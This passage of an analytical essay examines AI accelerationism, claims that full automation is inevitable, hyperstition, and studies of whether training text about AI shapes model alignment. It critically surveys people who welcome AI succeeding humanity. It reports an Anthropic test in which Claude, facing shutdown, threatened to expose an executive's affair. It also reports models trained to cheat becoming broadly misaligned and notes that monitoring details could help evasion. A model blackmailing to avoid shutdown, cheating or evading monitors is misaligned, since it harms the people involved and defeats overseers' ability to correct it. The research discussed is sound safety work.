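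Accelerationists are not the only people who worry about regulatory capture. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks Trump is foolish to say no regulation is needed, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. This seems to me the sensible way to take Sacks's charge. The charge gives Congress a reason to draft the rules without relying on the companies, but it has no bearing on whether the danger is real.

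### Influence and resemblance

In *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI*, d'Ancona writes that tech billionaires and far-right thinkers took up Land's vision. Two other works discuss Land as one of several figures. *On the Unhappy Consciousness of Neoreactionaries*, published by e-flux, casts the investor Peter Thiel as a king with Yarvin and Land as his knights. *Software, Sovereignty and the Post-Neoliberal Politics of Exit* (Smith and Burrows, 2021) examines the impact of Thiel, Yarvin, Land and Patri Friedman, who promotes floating cities.

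Some of the connections are documented. Thiel's venture capital firm invested in Yarvin's software company. J. D. Vance, now vice president, cited Yarvin approvingly in a 2021 podcast, although he was talking about replacing civil servants, not about AI. Andreessen named Land one of his patron saints, which suggests that he had read Land or wanted to appear to have read him.

The documented influence between Thiel and Land runs from Thiel to Land. Thiel wrote in 2009 that he no longer believed "freedom and democracy are compatible", and in 2012 Land quoted the sentence as a milestone for the movement he was describing. Thiel's hopes for the future also differ from Land's. Topinka's *Back to a Past that Was Futuristic* quotes a 2017 interview in which Thiel said that many people want to return to the future of *The Jetsons* and *Star Trek*, two shows full of human beings.

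The link from Land to current AI policy is weaker still. Sacks's complaints about cartels and panic make sense without reference to Land, and American conservatives were opposing business regulation long before the Warwick writings on cyborgs. They had ordinary commercial and political reasons to reach the same conclusion as Land, so their agreement with him is poor evidence of his influence.

Toscano, a critic of what he calls technofascism, also warns against overemphasizing what the tech right says. Many of the legal and technical tools that far-right politicians now use were built earlier, under both liberal and conservative governments. His main example is Palantir, which sells data analysis to armies and immigration authorities. Its chief executive, Alex Karp, has boasted of the West's "obvious innate superiority", yet he and the company have given money to Democrats, including Kamala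 Harris. After the Democrats won the 2026 midterm elections, Karp said he had been a Democrat all his life and all of Palantir's products were essentially progressive.

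## Inevitability and self-fulfilling predictions

The AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* assumed that governments acting together could slow AI down. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, argue that people can only postpone it. All three work at Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate whole jobs. Fortune reported that the head of the campaign group PauseAI US called Besiroglu a traitor when he announced that he was leaving the research group Epoch AI for Mechanize. The essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs at the company, so all three have a financial interest in its conclusion, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

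### The stream and the valley

Barnett and colleagues compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, and reject the picture of humanity as a ship's captain who can choose a destination. In their analogy, people can put barriers in the stream's way, but the water still reaches the valley floor.

They think inventions become available in a fixed order, because each depends on earlier ones, and that somebody makes each invention soon after it becomes possible. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way of smelting aluminium. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray each filed papers for a telephone. By the essay's estimate, the computing power needed for GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained the model in 2022. Whole societies converge too. The Aztecs and the Spanish had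 developed separately for over 10,000 years when they met in 1519, yet both had irrigated fields, cities laid out in grids, and officials who collected taxes.

A better vacuum cleaner still needs a person in every room, while a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. Barnett and colleagues argue that companies and countries that insist on keeping human workers will therefore fall behind those that don't. They conclude that the choice between AI that helps workers and AI that replaces them is a false one, and that people can affect when full automation arrives but not whether it does. Their forecast is about jobs rather than human extinction, and it is less fatalistic than unconditional accelerationism, which denies that anyone can steer the process.

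The evidence from double inventions shows that no single inventor was necessary. If Hall had died young, we would still have cheap aluminium. But it doesn't show what would have happened if every industrial country had banned the process, because none tried. It also leaves out anything that nobody invented.

The comparison with the Aztecs has similar problems. Barnett and colleagues list the concept of zero among the things both societies developed independently, but Spain got it from India by way of the Arab world. They also say that separate civilizations invented the wheel independently. People in ancient Mexico did have the idea, but it led to a different technology. They put wheels on small clay figures and, as far as archaeologists know, never built carts, probably because they had no animals to pull them.

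### Technologies that people held back

Barnett and colleagues consider two apparent counterexamples. The first is that the United States nearly stopped building nuclear power stations, which they say was easy because coal, oil and gas do the same job for a similar price. The second is that governments have prevented human cloning. They admit that this example seems genuine, but reply that cloning would take many decades to give a country any advantage and has been feasible for only about one generation.

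Their considered claim is therefore narrower than the image of the stream suggests. They argue that attempts to prevent a technology will fail when it offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages. Their main example is nuclear weapons, which many countries built despite international efforts to stop them.

Nuclear weapons support this claim only in part. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Today nine do. Germany and Japan could have built them and haven't, and South Africa dismantled the six it had. But nobody prevented the bomb from being built, and if a single superintelligent AI could do irreversible damage, limiting the technology to nine owners would offer little protection.

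The essay's other examples are weaker. One is the failure of Catholic monarchies to stop the growth of Protestantism by censoring the printing press. Censorship did fail in Germany, but in Spain and Italy censors and inquisitors kept Protestants to a tiny minority for centuries. Another is the American government's failure to contain strong encryption in the 1990s. One programmer could write an encryption program and anyone could copy it for free, whereas training a leading AI model takes an enormous number of chips, most of them from one company. A government can therefore find data centres more easily than copies of a program, at least until better methods make such large data centres unnecessary.

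Still, it is hard to name a technology with quick, overwhelming advantages that the whole world has permanently given up. Biological weapons come close, since most countries renounced them in a 1972 treaty, but their military value was doubtful and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after signing. The narrower claim therefore has not been refuted, though it rests on few cases. It is also hard to disprove, because its defenders can describe any successful effort to give up a technology as a delay. Barnett and colleagues think one generation without human clones is too short to tell us much, but they don't say how many generations would be enough.

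They also treat delay as if it hardly mattered. Suppose a company could build a superintelligence in five years, while researchers need eight years to learn how to control one. With a four-year delay, the superintelligence would still arrive, but a year after the means of controlling it instead of three years before.

### Will, can't and should

People often use "inevitability" for three different claims. The first is a forecast that AI will eventually do all human work. The second is that no single company or country can stop this. The third is that people should speed it up.

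The essay's remarks about competition are good evidence that nobody can stop AI alone. The employees who signed the letter agree, which is why they asked for an international effort. Towns along a river might jointly pay for a flood-control dam that none of them could build alone. Governments might not keep a similar agreement, but the fact that each would be helpless alone doesn't show whether they would.

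Barnett and colleagues give a separate argument for hastening automation. They expect it to bring material abundance, cures that could greatly lengthen billions of lives, and perhaps an end to chronic pain. These are serious benefits, and if the forecast is right, each year of delay would mean deaths that could have been prevented. But the essay doesn't discuss the risk that moving faster makes a disaster that kills all eight billion people more likely. Adding one percentage point to the chance of such a disaster would cause 80 million deaths on average, which is more than automating a year earlier would prevent even if it saved all of the roughly 60 million people who die each year.

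### Hyperstition

The accelerationists at Warwick had a different account of how the future comes about. They coined the word "hyperstition", from "hyper" and "superstition", for an idea that helps to make itself true. O’Sullivan, in *Accelerationism, Hyperstition and Myth-Science*, quotes the four characteristics that the CCRU listed on its website:

1. "Element of effective culture that makes itself real." People act on a story or idea in ways that produce what it describes.
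2. "Fictional quantity functional as a time-traveling device." A picture of the future changes the present, as if the future had sent it back to arrange its own arrival.
3. "Coincidence intensifier." Events seem to fall into a pattern around the idea, which O'Sullivan regards as a side effect of the time travel.
4. "Call to the Old Ones." These are the monsters of H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, who stand here for inhuman forces breaking into history.

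Land later gave a plainer definition in an interview that Carstens (2013), in *Delphi Carstens Hyperstition Tedx*, published with a commentary. He called hyperstition "a positive feedback circuit including culture as a component". A superstition is merely false, he explained, while a hyperstition works as a cause of its own truth. Confidence in an economy can make it grow, for instance, and the fictional idea of cyberspace drew in the investment that turned it into something real. (Engineers had linked the first computers of what became the internet in 1969, more than a decade before novelists wrote about cyberspace, so the fiction can't have done all the work.)

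The left also borrowed the idea. Alex Williams wanted stories powerful enough to draw people towards a post-capitalist future. O'Sullivan points out that Williams kept the feedback loops but left out the Old Ones.

The American sociologist Robert K. Merton, whom Barnett and colleagues quote on simultaneous discoveries, coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948 and used a bank run as his example. The magazine 421 uses the same example and notes that people act because of a *supposed* run, and their actions cause a real one.

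A hypothetical bank has 1,000 depositors with £1,000 each. It keeps £200,000 in cash and has lent the rest to people who will repay it over twenty years. In a normal week, 50 depositors withdraw their money. Then a newspaper predicts that the bank will fail. If 100 of the other 950 depositors believe the prediction, 150 people withdraw, the bank pays them all, and the prediction is wrong. If 200 believe it, 250 people try to withdraw, the cash runs out, and everyone else now has good reason to join the queue. The bank's loans are the same in both cases, but it fails if more than 150 of the other depositors believe the prediction.

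Changing the rules can remove the threshold. If the government guarantees every deposit, someone who believes the forecast has little reason to hurry to the bank.

If instead the borrowers have gone bankrupt and the loans are worthless, the bank will fail whatever the newspaper prints, and a run will only make it fail sooner.

Barnett and colleagues think full automation will happen whatever people believe, like the failure of the second bank. Hyperstition describes outcomes that happen because people believe in them, as with the first bank. Nobody can consistently apply both accounts to the same outcome, because if belief in a future ruled by machines causes that future, enough disbelief would have prevented it. Land could answer, in the spirit of his comparison with Calvinism, that the belief was inevitable too. But people could say the same in a world where belief in a treaty to restrain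 AI had produced one, so this answer gives us no way to tell which of these worlds we live in.

Believing that a race to superintelligence is inevitable might help cause one. Two governments both have a reason to race if each expects the other to do so no matter what, but they may hold back if each expects the other to keep an agreement that inspectors can check. *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 series of essays, predicted that the United States would race China to build superintelligence. A LessWrong discussion, *Examples of self-fulfilling prophecies in AI alignment*, suggests that the series may have contributed to the race. That is plausible, but the two countries were already competing over chips before he wrote it.

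### Do stories about AI change how AI behaves?

Language models offer a much more direct way for a prediction to fulfil itself, because they learn from what people write. Developers first train a model to predict a vast amount of text (pretraining) and then train it to be a useful assistant (post-training). If the text contains many descriptions of machines betraying their makers, a model trained to act as an AI assistant might behave like those machines. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, described this worry in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*, published under his online name, TurnTrout (2025). According to Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, he also told a journalist that it was still "pretty hypothetical".

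Tice, Radmard and colleagues ran the first controlled test in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). They trained four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading systems have. They trained the first on ordinary web text and the second on the same text with most discussion of AI removed, including science-fiction villains such as HAL 9000. They trained the other two on the ordinary text plus millions of invented articles, stories and lectures about AIs, which made up about 1 per cent of the total. The AIs in these invented texts behaved badly for one model and well for the other.

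The researchers then put 4,174 situations to each model and offered it a good and a bad course of action. In one, the model has to design its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to its own. The invented documents covered situations like those in the questions drawn from articles, but not those drawn from a textbook. These are the percentages of bad choices before any post-training:

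| What the model read | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45 | 40 |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Documents about bad AIs added | 51 | 40 |
| Documents about good AIs added | 9 | 6 |

A model that guessed would choose badly half the time, so the first model's 45 per cent looks more like guessing than a preference for bad answers. Adding billions of words about malicious AI raised that rate only to about 50 per cent, and made no difference on the textbook questions. Removing text about AI improved results on both sets of questions, which is the best evidence here that ordinary writing about AI does some harm. But the filter flagged over 9 per cent of the pretraining text, much of it not about malicious AI, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from removing the text that was.

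The documents about good AIs had by far the largest effect, and it lasted through post-training. When the researchers also instructed the finished models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on documents about good AIs chose badly 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the ordinary model. Even the model trained on extra documents about bad AIs ended up behaving better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away.

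In March 2026 OpenAI trained a larger model, similar to its o4-mini, on the same documents, and then gave it the kind of reasoning training that commercial models get. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that on Tice and colleagues' questions the results were in the expected order, though the differences were smaller. In more realistic conversations, documents about good AIs and bad AIs had mostly similar effects, and both left the model behaving as well as, or better than, one trained without them. When the models acted as agents, there was no significant difference on average. One possible explanation is that training on any documents about the problem makes good behaviour easier to learn.

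Anthropic got more encouraging results. In a 2025 test, its model Claude controlled the email of a fictional company, discovered that an executive planned to shut it down, and threatened to reveal his affair. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, concluded that Claude's safety training hadn't covered such situations, so it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave. When they trained a model on stories about admirable AIs and documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, its rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent. The improvement from such documents survived reinforcement learning.

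Anthropic then announced on X that the original source of the blackmail was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Simon Lermen objects in *Anthropic's focus on hyperstition* that the research has little bearing on that claim. He is largely right, because a remedy can work without revealing the cause, and Anthropic didn't retrain Claude without the sinister stories to see whether the blackmail stopped. One of its most effective remedies was a small set of conversations in which the AI advises a *person* with an ethical dilemma. The good stories do show that pretraining text can matter, which makes Anthropic's explanation more plausible but doesn't establish it.

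Later studies found that such effects can be fragile. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested models of up to 110 billion parameters. One model was trained on 190 million tokens (fragments of words) about a charter for sharing out work fairly among ships' crews, then on 8,192 examples in which the fair choice was also the most profitable. When fairness and profit later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. Changing 164 of the examples to favour profit cut this to 13 per cent, although the model still praised the charter in conversation.

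In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) found a similar gap between models' words and behaviour. Models trained on documents presenting a kind of cheating as acceptable described it more favourably. But when further training taught them to cheat, they still became broadly misaligned, which the documents were meant to prevent.

So text about AI can change how a model predicts an AI will behave, but a small amount of later training can outweigh a large amount of such text. Tice's own laboratory now writes in *Announcing Geodesic Research* that using reinforcement learning to train models on long tasks may be the most important source of misalignment. Stories about AI could still become more influential. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports a concern of Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, that models may behave much worse once they think of themselves as superhuman AIs,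 because writing about superhuman AIs is far more negative.

### From models to societies

These experiments can't show whether forecasts fulfil themselves in society. Tice and colleagues could train the same model four times and change only its training text, but nobody can repeat the last twenty years without *The Terminator* and compare the results. People also read differently from models, because they can ask who made a prediction and why, and can set out to prove it wrong.

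Some predictions don't come true because people act on them. Chemists' warnings about the ozone layer led to the Montreal Protocol, so the worst of them didn't come true. Similarly, a newspaper's warning that a bank will fail can prevent the failure by persuading the central bank to lend the bank money. Land's definition of hyperstition covers only ideas that bring about what they describe, so it encourages us to notice those and forget the predictions that prevent what they describe.

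### Can warnings cause the disaster?

After Anthropic's announcement, Elon Musk asked on X, "So it was Yud's fault?" He meant Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that superintelligence could kill everyone. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *‘Maybe me too’* that Musk then said he might share the blame. Vermes (2026) objected in *Anthropic Says Claude Turned Evil for a Bizarre Reason* that Anthropic was blaming humanity's writings for a fault the company exists to prevent.

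Turner doesn't want people to stop warning about AI. He thinks self-censorship would make no real difference among the trillions of words that models are trained on, and that developers should change the training instead. One reader of *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* thanked him for this, fearing that others would use his idea as a "cudgel" against anyone who speculates about dangerous AI.

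Tice and colleagues' figures support him. Their documents about bad AIs came to about five billion tokens in pretraining alone, the equivalent of nearly 40,000 books of 100,000 words each, and raised the rate of bad choices by at most six percentage points. One more book of warnings could hardly matter, though all the writing about AI together might. Developers can also easily counteract the effect by adding examples of AIs behaving well. Warnings about AI, including the scenario *AI 2027*, helped Tice and colleagues decide what examples to write. They based many of their test situations on these warnings, then wrote documents in which AIs faced the same temptations and behaved well.

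The case for keeping some technical details out of training data is stronger. A model trained on an exact description of how its developers monitor it might be better able to evade that monitoring. Developers can filter out such documents without anyone having to stop publishing them for human readers.

The warnings have probably had more effect on people than on models. Fear of AI seems to have helped create some of the companies now racing to build it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in February 2023 that he thought Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate the development of human-level AI, by interesting many people in it and helping DeepMind get funding. Musk traces OpenAI's founding to his argument with Larry Page.

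Barnett and colleagues would presumably reply that somebody else would have founded similar companies within a few years. If so, the people who gave the warnings made little difference and deserve little of the blame. If not, people's beliefs about AI changed its course, and new warnings might change it again, this time towards an agreement to slow down.

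## Why visions of human extinction attract followers

Warnings that AI could kill everyone have a large audience. A much smaller number of people have concluded that they wouldn't mind if it did, or would even be glad. Nobody knows how many of them there are, and most explanations for their view come from people who dislike it.

### A full room in New York

The fullest eyewitness account is Sigal Samuel's Vox report on the symposium that Daniel Faggella, who promotes the idea of "worthy successors", held at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. Samuel met people there from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and from think tanks that help shape American AI policy. Brad Carson, a former congressman, argued that AI should be a tool for human flourishing. Faggella told him he was in "probably the only room in the country" where most people disagreed.

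Over drinks afterwards, a biologist said that AI should work out how to merge with humans, and that people should then "take it off the leash" and let it direct its own evolution and ours. The biologist expected only a select group of humans to survive. A researcher from a major AI company said he was okay "on the cosmic level" with nobody surviving, because AIs had learned from human writing and so the human spirit would in some sense live on.

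Samuel could name only the keynote speakers, so readers can't ask the others what they meant. Samuel concludes that successionism is "not a fringe view", but attendance at one invitation-only event can't show that. If the leading AI companies employed 20,000 people and only one in a hundred was a successionist, there would still be 200, enough for a symposium. The article does show that some people who build advanced AI hold this view and will cheerfully say so in friendly company.

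Other observers offer only impressions. According to Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier told the *Wall Street Journal* that the believers are few but hold very influential positions. Teslo (2026) wrote *Handing over humanity* three weeks after moving to San Francisco, and reports overhearing people say it would be acceptable for all humans to disappear if something better replaced them. Teslo doesn't think this opinion is common. Many more people seemed to hope that a benevolent AI would take control while humans lived on in comfort. Connor Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports such a handover. That estimate is a newcomer's guess, and it refers to support for AI control, not for human extinction.

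On 5 October 2026 Elon Musk posted on X that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the operating system. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reports that many readers took Musk to mean that machines should replace us. But a bootloader normally stays on the computer after it has done its job, so the metaphor leaves it unclear what Musk wants. The post had 5.61 million views and about 20,300 likes, but these figures don't measure how many people agreed or what they thought they were agreeing with.

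In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to systematically break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI from 2018 to March 2026. The guests reached 209 conclusions about existential risk. Only seven chains of reasoning, from six speakers, described AI as a successor species that makes humans obsolete, and the method classed all seven as pessimistic. One other speaker argued that extinction by AI would be less bad than extinction by disease, because the AI would probably have some higher purpose and the universe could go on doing something interesting. Four more, classed as optimistic, thought machines could carry life from Earth into space even if biological humans died.

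Only about 11 per cent of the basic disagreements in this debate were about values, compared with 40 per cent about claims of cause and effect. The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, make opposite forecasts but both treat extinction as unacceptable. Approval of extinction therefore seems rare among Fridman's guests. But Fridman chooses his guests, and someone who is indifferent to human extinction has good reason not to tell a huge audience. Speakers also leave many of their values unstated, so the language models had to infer them, and a model inferring a speaker's view of extinction will probably choose the most common one, that it is unacceptable.

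### What the surveys ask

Surveys of AI researchers usually ask how likely extinction is. IFLScience describes one that put the question to 2,778 of them, defining the outcome as human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The typical answer was 5 per cent. (IFLScience calls this the mean, but it was the median. Some much higher answers pulled the mean well above it.)

A researcher's estimate of the chance of human extinction doesn't show whether they would welcome it. Two researchers might both answer 20 per cent, and one might resign in protest while the other looked forward to extinction. A third might welcome extinction but answer 1 per cent. Respondents to the same survey also rated how good or bad the long-run effects of advanced AI would be, but human extinction was the example given of an "extremely bad" outcome, so a successionist had no obvious option to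 choose.

Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73 per cent of respondents in September 2026 said they were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival. This suggests disapproval, since people rarely worry about things they want. But someone might fear a violent takeover and still accept AI peacefully succeeding humanity.

The polling firm Blue Rose Research surveyed about 2,000 Americans on futures that AI companies describe as success. Teslo (2026), in *Building an unpopular world*, reports that 67 per cent viewed a future run by AI negatively, 68 per cent wanted humans to make all major decisions, and 72 per cent opposed legal rights for AI. People who reject a comfortable life under AI would presumably also reject being replaced by it.

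The wording of a poll question affects the answers, though. Beliefnet reports a poll of 1,496 likely voters aged 18 to 39, in which 41 per cent would let an advanced AI control most public policy decisions. Some 35 per cent would give it command of the world's largest militaries, but the purpose stated in the question was to reduce deaths in war. The respondents were also younger than the general public, so the two polls may conflict less than they seem to.

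None of these questions is about whether it would be acceptable for conscious, happy machines to replace humanity. A good question would also need to specify how humans disappear, because someone might accept a slow decline in births but reject a massacre.

### The end of the world as a religious story

Scholars of religion call a story apocalyptic when it describes a corrupt present, a coming rupture and a transformed world. In the Book of Revelation, Rome persecutes the faithful, God destroys it, and a new Jerusalem comes down from heaven. The Social Science Research Council compares religious and technological versions of the story, in which the transformed world may be a heavenly kingdom or a society where technology has ended scarcity. Rescue may come from God or from scientists who work out at the last second how to divert an asteroid.

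In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), the scholar of religion Robert Geraci argued that the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil repeat the structure of ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. In his account, both men feel trapped in weak and mortal bodies, expect a new world of machine intelligence, and hope to enter it in perfected form by copying their minds into computers. They trust evolution to bring this world about, whereas the ancient writers trusted God. Geraci also thought that such promises helped roboticists win prestige and funding.

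The pattern fits some accelerationists better than others. According to Vox, Guillaume Verdon calls e/acc a "meta-religion" about "having faith" in the universe's drive towards intelligence. Marc Andreessen fits poorly because he thinks technology has already made life good and wants more of the same. Nick Land's essays of the 1990s describe a corrupt present and give dates for the rupture, but they don't offer salvation to anyone.

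Strict successionism also offers no salvation. Revelation promises the faithful that they will live in the new Jerusalem, but successionists expect machines to live there instead. The researcher who told Samuel that the human spirit would survive in AI perhaps kept a little of that older promise. Geraci's account therefore explains the appeal of uploading one's mind much better than the appeal of human extinction.

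Peter Thiel uses the religious language openly. In September and October 2025 he gave four private lectures on the Antichrist in San Francisco, and newspapers obtained recordings. In Thiel's account, the Antichrist gains power by talking constantly about the end of the world, promises peace and safety, and uses people's fear to set up a world government that stops science. Thiel suggested such a person might resemble Eliezer Yudkowsky or the climate activist Greta Thunberg.

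Thiel's view of history has all three parts of the apocalyptic story: a stagnant present, a coming tyranny or war, and the Christian hope of what lies beyond. But he doesn't want to hurry the end, and is interested in the *katechon*, a force in Paul's second letter to the Thessalonians that holds the Antichrist back. An apocalyptic view of history can therefore lead even someone who opposes slowing technology to try to delay the end.

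A few months earlier, the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat had asked Thiel whether he would prefer the human race to endure. Thiel hesitated for some time, said he didn't know, and answered yes only when Douthat pressed him. Many people treated the clip as a confession, though a pause in an interview is weak evidence. Thiel went on to say he wanted people to transform their bodies and overcome death, and complained that transhumanism doesn't go far enough because it leaves out the soul. He may simply have been unsure whether such people would still belong to the human race, the ambiguity Torres wants journalists to notice.

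Warnings about AI can follow the apocalyptic pattern too. In many of them, companies behave recklessly, a superintelligence suddenly appears, and everyone dies unless researchers solve the problem in time and open the way to a far better future. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, James O'Sullivan (2025) accuses today's technological "prophets" of presenting godlike AI as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can protect us from it. This resemblance doesn't make the warnings false. An astronomer who discovered a large asteroid heading for Earth would also describe a disaster and a chance of rescue, and the sensible way to judge that warning would be to check the asteroid's orbit.

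### Relief from an uncomfortable thought

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Kulveit argues that ideas which relieve cognitive dissonance tend to spread, whether or not they are true. Cognitive dissonance is psychologists' term for the strain of holding two conflicting beliefs. Kulveit starts from a theory that the brain constantly predicts what will happen and tries to reduce its errors. Conflicting beliefs cause a strain similar to that of a wrong prediction.

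An engineer may know the argument that AI might kill everyone, spend his days making AI more capable, and want to think of himself as a good person. He may also feel sad that machines will outdo him, dread a dead universe, want to be on the winning side of history, and believe that technology generally improves life. If he believes that AI is humanity's rightful heir, these tensions disappear, because he can see himself as a hero on the winning side and expect the future to be good.

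Kulveit thinks people build visions of human extinction from ideas that are already popular, such as disgust at human cruelty, guilt about the environment, opposition to racism and the image of AI as a child. Sutton used that last image in an interview quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, asking whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. Most would be horrified, and a listener who shares their horror may not ask whether an AI is much like a child.

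AIs might also spread the idea. Kulveit argues that in places with little moderation, chatbot personas that claim to be conscious and arouse sympathy will get more attention and resources from users, so they will multiply. Companies counteract this by training their models to seem harmless and sometimes to deny being conscious. He expects most AIs to promote softer ideas, such as partnership with humans, instead of replacement.

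His theory makes a prediction that a survey could test. The strain should be greatest among people close to AI development, and it should increase as superhuman AI approaches. If so, successionism should be more common among engineers who train leading models than among accountants at the same companies, and engineers who change careers should tend to lose interest in it.

The historical evidence for Kulveit's theory that successionism relieves the strain of building AI that might be dangerous is mixed. Moravec was already cheerful about humanity's end in 1989, when superhuman AI was a distant prospect, and some defenders of the view, such as Shiller, don't build AI at all. Kulveit also mentions that engineers can relieve the strain more easily by telling themselves that good people should build AI first, that they need to be close to the work to make it safe, or that the risk is low. He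 says successionism is less common than these beliefs, but his theory doesn't explain why anyone prefers it.

The underlying psychology is less certain than it once seemed. In 1959 Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had students spend an hour on dull tasks, such as turning pegs, then paid them to tell the next person that the tasks were enjoyable. On a scale from −5 to +5, students who received $1 later rated the tasks 1.35 on average, while those who received $20 rated them −0.05. Festinger reasoned that the students paid $20 had a good enough excuse for lying, while those paid $1 had to persuade themselves they had told the truth.

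In 2024, however, 39 laboratories with 4,898 participants repeated a similar experiment, in which students wrote an essay against their own opinion. According to dissonance theory, students who feel free to refuse should change their minds more than students who have no choice, but they didn't. Writing the essay did shift opinions compared with writing about something neutral, so people may well drift towards what they say and do, as Kulveit's theory requires, but it is less clear that dissonance is the reason.

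### San Francisco, mathematics and loneliness

The opponent of successionism who told the parable of the plastic forest looks for cultural causes of the view's appeal. One is San Francisco, where homeless people sit in broken wheelchairs while spotless driverless cars go by. A person who generalizes from this might decide that everything human is corrupt and everything mechanical is wonderful.

A second cause is the habit of trusting procedures over people. Medical researchers need a review board's approval, and governments follow slow purchasing rules, because somebody once abused their freedom to decide. On this view, obeying an AI is the ultimate procedure, because nobody has to take responsibility for a choice made by pure intelligence.

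The essayist thinks the deepest cause is an almost religious love of mathematics. A gifted child finds school easy, wins prizes, and discovers a world in which everything fits together, unlike the world of other people. Some programmers take large pay cuts to work in a programming language they find elegant. Someone who spends years absorbed in such things may start to think that what is good about humanity must exist in a purer form elsewhere. The last cause is the history of moral progress. People came to oppose racism and cruelty to animals partly by caring about something more general than their own group, and successionists extend that concern to AI but leave humans out of it.

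This is a perceptive description of a mood, and the essayist admits to feeling the pull of mathematics too. But it doesn't predict well who becomes a successionist. Moravec worked in Pittsburgh, Sutton works in Alberta, and Land wrote at Warwick before he moved to Shanghai. Yudkowsky, who loves mathematics and has long lived near San Francisco, has spent decades trying to stop machines from killing everyone.

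In an interview, *What’s driving transhumanism to become more popular these days?* (2026), the philosopher Shannon Vallor attributes the appeal of these visions to loneliness. She argues that people are tired, isolated and uncertain about the future, so they find it hard to have faith in one another. In her view, some people present this distrust as an enlightened new outlook rather than a symptom of social breakdown. But a great many people are lonely, and hardly any of them conclude that AI should replace humanity. Loneliness might only make people more willing to listen to the idea.

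### Money, status and the pleasure of shocking people

Some people have a financial reason to favour faster AI development. Vox reports that Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, put "e/acc" in his social media profile and invested in Verdon's company. Money doesn't explain a wish for human extinction, because investors wouldn't survive to profit from it, but it might make people slower to ask where their work is leading.

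Status probably matters more. Qureshi, summarizing an interview about Silicon Valley's culture, reports that "doomer" has become the lowest-status label there, used for pessimists who would have vetoed the Industrial Revolution. People win admiration by building something disruptive, and some companies now boast that they will replace all human labour. Among people who admire disruption, sounding relaxed about the end of humanity is an easy way to seem bold. Some who talk this way may not mean it, which would make successionism look more popular than it is.

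Visions of human extinction are also easier to accept for people who never meet anyone who would object. Teslo quotes an interview with Tao Lin, an Anthropic researcher who expects AI to leave nearly everyone permanently unemployable. Lin said that people should be angry with AI developers, then explained why this wasn't a worry: "We live in a bubble. I won't meet those people." Lin was candid, and was talking about jobs rather than extinction, but the same isolation makes it easier to speak calmly about other people's future.

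Land's writing attracts readers in a different way. He mixes technical jargon with horror fiction and often describes catastrophes in the present tense, as if they had already begun. This makes readers feel they are among the few who have noticed, and lets them enjoy hearing someone say what polite people won't. Faggella does this more mildly when he invites his audience to consider "unpolite, uncouth" possibilities.

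In 1757 the philosopher Edmund Burke argued that terror can delight us at a distance but is simply terrible when it comes too close. If Burke was right, Land's readers should enjoy the idea of human extinction less as AI grows more powerful. Kulveit's theory predicts that AI developers will find successionism more attractive, because they will need more comfort. Both could be right, since Kulveit's theory is about people who build AI, and a student who read *Meltdown* in 1994 had no such work to feel guilty about.

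### Explaining opponents away

Several readers of Kulveit's essay pointed out that anyone can say their opponents hold a belief because it suits them. One recalled the economist Tyler Cowen's similar suggestion that people who *fear* AI enjoy having a hugely important secret. If such explanations were enough to discredit a belief, they would discredit nearly every belief, including Kulveit's. Another reader complained that the language of memes makes an old accusation sound scientific without any experiment that could prove it wrong.

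Both sides of the AI debate make such accusations. Koçak and colleagues found that one of Fridman's guests attributed fears of extinction to clever men's anxiety about losing status, and another compared those fears to a new religion. Six guests on the other side argued that complacency and denial stop people from taking the danger seriously.

Kulveit replied that he doesn't think most ideas spread by relieving tension. People stop at red lights, for instance, because the rule is useful. He thinks successionism needs a special explanation because it doesn't help anyone predict events, make things or cooperate, and because almost no philosophers endorse it. Questions about ultimate value are so hard, he added, that people can find profound-sounding reasons for practically any answer, so they tend to choose one that fits beliefs they adopted for other reasons.

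This is a fair reason to look for causes besides good arguments, but it applies to Kulveit's side as well. The belief that humanity should continue for billions of years doesn't help anyone predict or make things either, and it suits most people very well.

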